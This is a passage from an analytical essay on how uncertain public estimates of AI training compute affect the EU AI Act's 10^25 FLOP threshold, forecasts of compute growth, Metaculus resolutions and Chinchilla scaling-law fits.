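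Applying the same calculation to each of the 25 models gives a rough idea of how reliable the count is. If "High-precision" means a threefold interval, "Low-precision" a tenfold one and "Speculative" a 31-fold one, the probabilities add up to about 19 models above the threshold. About six would then be on the list by mistake, and some of the 22 that Epoch AI left out would belong on it. The true number of mistakes is probably smaller, because these intervals are too wide for models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose size and data Meta disclosed. Errors in the two directions offset each other, so the total is more reliable than most of the individual entries near the threshold.

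Two of those entries belong to Mistral, the only European developer on the list. Epoch AI's cost-based estimate for Mistral Large is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With a tenfold interval, the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is 53 per cent. Inflection-2 is even closer, with a reported figure of 1.0 × 10^25. The law applies only above 10^25, so whether it covers Inflection-2 depends on digits that Inflection did not publish. A notification to the Commission could have the same problem, because 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant digits.

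Later reports of the count repeat familiar errors. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 to an Epoch AI report of April 2026. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) gave a count above 30. Epoch AI's list had already reached 33 in 2025, so the apparent doubling most likely comes from comparing two different counts.

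A correct count of models above 10^25 FLOP still wouldn't equal the number of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example, and that companies that modify models could add to the total. They were also unsure whether video generators counted as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, indicate that video generators generally do, so OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models would be regulated if Epoch AI is right about their compute. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and that includes nearly every model on Epoch AI's list.

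The number of models above a threshold also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. The Commission similarly treats everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as the same model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company keeps for internal use may also fall under the Act. Public lists omit any such models that are unknown outside the company.

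### Objections about measurement

Defenders of these thresholds usually say that other measures are worse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute can be measured and correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. On this view, a moderate error does limited harm, because a model that crosses the line by mistake is examined unnecessarily but not banned. The Act allows for such mistakes. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most capable, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it is among the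 most capable.

One objection to compute thresholds is that synthetic data, self-play and computation used while answering have blurred the line between training a model and running it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, acknowledges this and proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with exclusions allowed under stated criteria. The Commission drew on advice from the same group of experts, and its guidelines use nearly the same wording.

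This deals with much of the ambiguity, but Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance, including this rule, on limited data and informal talks with company employees. They write that, among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or compute. One of the four authors, Jaime Sevilla, works at Epoch AI, so some of the people who estimate compute from outside the companies have also helped define how developers should count it.

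Another objection is that a regulator can't verify what a developer reports. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two calculation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. They add that the companies that supply computing power could confirm its use without seeing a developer's secrets. Comparing the methods is useful only if their inputs come from separate records, which was not the case for the leaked GPT-4 figures. A regulator would learn more by taking chip-hours from a cloud company's bills and the number of tokens from the developer's training logs.

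ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* proposes using public estimates such as Epoch AI's to cross-check audits. These estimates could expose only gross under-reporting. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be good grounds for an inquiry if xAI reported less than 10^25. But the public estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large would be no evidence against a reported figure of 8 × 10^24 from Mistral.

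Developers are divided, or at least ambivalent, about compute thresholds. Cohere, which builds language models, concedes in its critical primer *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute figures are externally verifiable and available early in development. An industry submission on the draft guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepts compute "for now" as an imperfect proxy, on the grounds that developers will have to track it anyway to work out their energy use. The submission also asks for an optional alternative based on capabilities, but acknowledges that benchmarks become saturated and lack standard methods.

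The case for measuring capability directly has grown stronger as efficiency has improved. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a comment that DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less compute while many other models exceeded the threshold. A study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from varied benchmarks into a few measures of capability.

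When developers disclose little about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from test scores, and readers compare the result with a threshold that lawmakers chose as a stand-in for capability. The scores themselves would be a more direct measure of capability, without the error that the conversion to compute adds.

### Enforcement and pressure to raise the threshold

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days earlier, its evaluation unit reportedly had 36 staff, about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's old list (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested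 technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The 30 per cent margin and the rules on what to count therefore still come from non-binding guidelines.

Governments began asking for a higher threshold before the rules took effect. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were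 likely to exceed the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

Any new threshold would bring back the first kind of error. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so a regulator would need to know roughly how much compute was used to train the twentieth. Among the models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Using the later estimate for GPT-4.5 would add that model.

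Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This would keep the number of covered models steadier, but each company's duties would depend on another company's compute. If the largest run is Grok 4, at Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. The lower estimate for Grok 4, which allows for slower post-training, would put it at 3.8 × 10^25, and the forum estimate for Claude Mythos would put it at 1.2 × 10^26. A developer could therefore know its own total exactly and still not know whether its model was covered. The Commission could avoid most of this uncertainty by basing the threshold on figures that developers report to it in confidence, but outsiders would then be unable to check how it was set.

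## Effects on forecasts

When a law applies to models above a threshold, an error in one estimate can determine whether a model is covered. A forecast uses many estimates at once, so the effect of errors depends on whether they are shared, random or changing over time.

Most forecasts assume that training compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year:

compute after *t* years = compute now × *g*^*t*

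Suppose every estimate in a database is three times too high. The ratios between models are still right, and so is the growth factor. Only the date at which compute reaches a given level is wrong, by the logarithm of the error divided by the logarithm of the growth factor. At growth of 5 times a year:

threefold error: ln 3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.7 years

tenfold error: ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

An error in the growth factor is worse because it compounds. If two forecasters start from the same figure, but one assumes growth of 4 times a year and the other 6, their forecasts differ by a factor of 5 after four years and 58 after ten.

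Random errors partly cancel when a trend line is fitted through many models, but errors that change over time change its slope. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute but not GPT-4's, so any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over into the growth rate between them. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 implies that compute grew 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, growth was between 3.0 and 6.7 times a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's old estimate implies growth of 1.8 times a year, and its revised estimate implies 4.5. A trend fitted to dozens of models is less sensitive to such errors. But developers now disclose less than they used to, so the least certain estimates are for recent models, at the end of the line, where errors affect the slope most.

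### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, about an 11.5-fold increase each year. The original version, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Extrapolated over ten years, the two figures produce forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

OpenAI's analysis covered 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo Zero. Like Epoch AI, OpenAI counted operations or worked from chip-time, and it aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. Some inputs were rougher. For Google's translation system, for example, OpenAI multiplied the result by about 32 because the production version had used far more data than the version in the paper, but had run through that data only once.

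Errors of this size can't explain the gap between growth of 11.5 times a year and the current estimate of about 5. OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's. Growth of 5 times a year over the five years between them would have given a factor of about 3,000, so OpenAI's ratio would have to be 100 times too high to explain the gap.

The period and the choice of models explain the difference from OpenAI's result much better. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. They concluded that either the longer period or a separate trend for very large models was enough to explain the difference. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, they multiplied each one by a random number between a half and two and refitted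 the line 1,000 times. This tests for random errors but not for errors that change over time. They picked out the very large models by eye and chose the statistical cut-off afterwards, and they say that other readings of the data are possible.

The published growth rates differ widely:

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 times |
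| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models | 2012 to 2022 | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models only | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5 times |

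In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tentatively suggested that training compute grew quickly at first because researchers had been using far less hardware than they could have. The move from a few gaming chips to a large cluster can happen only once. The training compute of language models likewise grew 9.5 times a year while they were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds, and about 5 times a year afterwards. Because the two AlphaGo systems were so large for their time, including them lowers the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

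Extending OpenAI's trend produced badly wrong forecasts. Two months after OpenAI published the trend, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) explored what would follow if it continued. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the trend implies a training run of roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020, but GPT-3, which came out that month, took 3.14 × 10^23. According to Sevilla and colleagues, a 2022 report by Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month doubling to project training costs and concluded that such growth was unsustainable. That conclusion was correct, but growth at that rate had probably ended years earlier. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

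In 2024, Epoch AI tested its estimated growth rate for training compute by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4 times a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra's, and growth of 5 times a year gave 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI compared these projections with its own estimates of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, and called the Gemini Ultra estimate the model's "actual" compute. Both estimates were also in the data behind the trend, so the test shows only that the trend fits Epoch AI's database. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 37), Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI said that compiling the database often involved "a lot of guesswork".

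Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, was 4.2 times a year, near the bottom of that interval. If compute for the largest run had kept growing 5 times a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The forum estimate for Claude Mythos is about a quarter of that. Growth may have slowed, or a company may have completed a larger run without disclosing it, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which.

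### Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold

A forecast of the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends on the level of compute, its growth rate and its spread across models. Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that AI would use. Epoch AI's database gave historical growth of 6.3 times a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean gave 3.4. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of Epoch's, a choice they call subjective, and got 4.1. The weighting matters because after four years, compute growing at the higher rate would be 12 times as large as compute growing at the lower one.

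They then assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the next two years. They let the largest run take between 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute, and divided the rest among smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times larger together received roughly ten times as much compute. Across 1,000 simulations, the median was 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 45 to 148.

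Epoch AI published its own projection a month later. It started from the largest run and multiplied investment in hardware, performance per dollar and training time, which gave growth of 4.6 times a year. It then used the historical spread of compute to fill in the smaller models. The two sets of medians are fairly close at first:

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval | Epoch AI, median |
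|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 |

Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2029 ranges from 61 models if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Epoch AI lowered its assumptions for 2030 after finding that the first version would have required an implausible amount of electricity. The early agreement between the two projections is weak support for either, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

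That database includes models based on citations, cost, number of users, record performance or historical importance, so it often omits smaller ones. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Kumar and Manning say that leaving out smaller models makes their medians too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest runs, and that their intervals don't allow for this. They also excluded 2024 when fitting, because models enter the database months late.

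Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within the 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but their main inputs came from the same years, so the check mostly shows that the intervals are wide enough to cover the data used to produce them. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using data only up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and missed by 5 models on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. This test used a simpler version of the method, without the investment assumptions.

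Four models released by the end of 2025 have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. This count is within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11 but well below Epoch AI's median of 10. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, but several leading models without an estimate may exceed that threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP had reached 33 by mid-2025, and Kumar and Manning had projected 32 to 64 by the end of that year. There are still too few estimates for 2026 models to check the projection of 24.

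A shared error in the estimates would change these counts, because the threshold is a fixed number. If every estimate were three times too high, only the models projected above 3 × 10^26 FLOP would actually be above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2028 would then fall from 81 to about 50, still inside their interval. Their median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run would not change, because an error shared by all the estimates doesn't affect the ratios between them.

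### Scoring forecasts against an estimate

More than a year before GPT-4's release, Tamay (2022) asked forecasters on the site Metaculus, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. Metaculus resolved the question on 23 October 2023 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecasters' median was 1.3 × 10^25, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 4.9 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25.

Metaculus's answer for GPT-4's training compute is identical to Epoch AI's estimate. Metaculus therefore scored forecasters on how well they predicted an outside estimate, which it recorded as the outcome without its uncertainty interval. Measured against that estimate, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6. If GPT-4 took a third as much compute as estimated, the median was too high by a factor of 1.9, and forecasters who guessed 7 × 10^24 FLOP lost points even though they were right. If it took three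 times as much, the median was too low by a factor of nearly 5.

Metaculus resolved two other questions about GPT-4 differently, despite the same gap in the evidence. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Matthew_Barnett, 2022) covered the same quantity in other units. The forecast was 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in January 2025. It also resolved *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (RyanBeck, 2022) as "Ambiguous". The forecast for that question was 1,765 billion, almost exactly the 8 × 220 billion that George Hotz had described on a podcast. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's training compute nor its parameter count, so the different outcomes must come from the questions' rules or from how Metaculus applied them.

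Scoring a forecast against an estimate is reasonable if the rules specify this in advance. For example, the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* resolves on OpenAI's own figure or, failing that, on the "first credible estimates" in a named database. The word "first" could matter, since Epoch AI later raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 about sixfold. One commenter on the market took Epoch AI's early figure for Grok 3, applied a doubling time of five months and predicted around 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.3 × 10^25, about a sixteenth of that. Most of the error came from assuming that OpenAI would follow the trend, whereas it had focused on post-training a smaller model.

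A question can also avoid the problem by stating its threshold as a number. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) set its threshold at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP and described this as about 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong, the description is wrong too, but the threshold doesn't change. The question opened in May 2023, so forecasters were using the estimate as a point of comparison five months before Metaculus recorded it as a result.

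### An error in a fitted formula

Some forecasts go further and convert compute into ability, using scaling laws. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models in 2022 and then a larger one, Chinchilla, according to what they had found. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

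Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 data points from a chart in the paper, reading the size and compute from each point's position and the loss from its colour. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula:

| | DeepMind's fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
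| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's column uses values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source file. The published text rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical training set. The larger problem was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so the fitting software stopped before finding the best fit. This also produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed the cause of the error.

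The error had little effect on the paper's best-known advice. The other two methods had already led DeepMind to train Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit agrees with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust. The other two methods may have faults too, though. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites another 2026 paper on systematic biases in the second method.

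Forecasts that used the Chinchilla formula itself were more exposed to its errors. Epoch AI's "direct approach", explained in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, estimates when AI could write scientific papers that a reader can't tell from a human's. The closer a model's loss is to *E*, the more text a reader needs to tell its writing from a human's. Epoch AI chose the length of text over which the two had to be indistinguishable, allowed for human readers being worse than ideal judges, and used the formula to find the compute required. It then projected when developers could afford that much compute, and got a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2033.

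This method depends on the gap between *L* and *E*, which is where the two fits disagree. If a developer divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the gap shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power αβ ÷ (α + β). That exponent is 0.155 in DeepMind's fit and 0.178 in the replication. At Chinchilla's own compute, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, DeepMind's fit gives a gap of 0.22 and the replication 0.16. To bring the gap down to 0.016 takes:

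DeepMind's fit: about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP

Replication: about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP

The published fit therefore overestimates the required compute by a factor of about 70, equivalent to 2.7 years of fivefold annual growth. Convergence Analysis reports that correcting the fit makes the forecast date earlier. In Epoch AI's model the shift would be smaller than 2.7 years, because better algorithms also reduce the required compute each year.

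The corrected date is also imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues give *E* a standard error of 0.03, nearly twice the gap of 0.016 in this example. For the date to be right, the formula would also have to hold at hundreds of thousands of times Chinchilla's compute. Convergence Analysis found the forecast quite sensitive to two inputs that nobody has measured, the length of text that counts as indistinguishable and the allowance for human readers.

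### Forecasts measured in GPT-4s

Many forecasts mention GPT-4's compute without depending on it. Romeo Dean, whose growth rate Kumar and Manning used, also wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. According to Kumar and Manning, his forecast has the number of AI chips growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, their efficiency by 1.65, and the share of them in use for AI by 1.5. None of these figures comes from GPT-4, so a wrong estimate of GPT-4's compute wouldn't change the forecast's growth in compute. It would change only statements about how many times larger than GPT-4 a future model will be.

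The same holds for the growth of data centres. Lee expects the largest site to go from 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in late 2025 to over 225 by the end of 2027. Even if both numbers were wrong by the same factor of 3 in the same direction, the predicted increase would still be tenfold.

Epoch AI's projection that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030 also barely depends on GPT-4. Epoch AI derived it from limits on electricity, chips, data and communication speed. For electricity, it started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had disclosed was trained on 16,000 chips, and calculated how much power a run 5,000 times larger would need.

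The comparison that made this projection memorable is much less secure. Epoch AI wrote that such a model would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which implies about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and two steps of 10,000 times each. GPT-4's compute enters this comparison twice, once as the top of the first step and once as the bottom of the second, so any error in it is squared:

| GPT-4's true compute | Step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Compute for another step of that size |
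|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,500 times | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 times | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 30,000 times | 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP |

A threefold error in GPT-4's compute becomes roughly a ninefold error in the compute needed for the next step. If compute grows fivefold a year, that shifts the forecast by about 1.4 years. Uncertainty about the growth rate has a larger effect. Between 2024 and 2030, sixfold annual growth leads to 11 times as much compute as fourfold annual growth.

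Forecasters on Metaculus are also predicting when a developer will release a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and their median is the end of May 2029. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is off by a factor of three, the date when a model reaches that multiple would shift by about eight months. Metaculus will need a figure for GPT-4's compute to resolve the question, and OpenAI has not published one.
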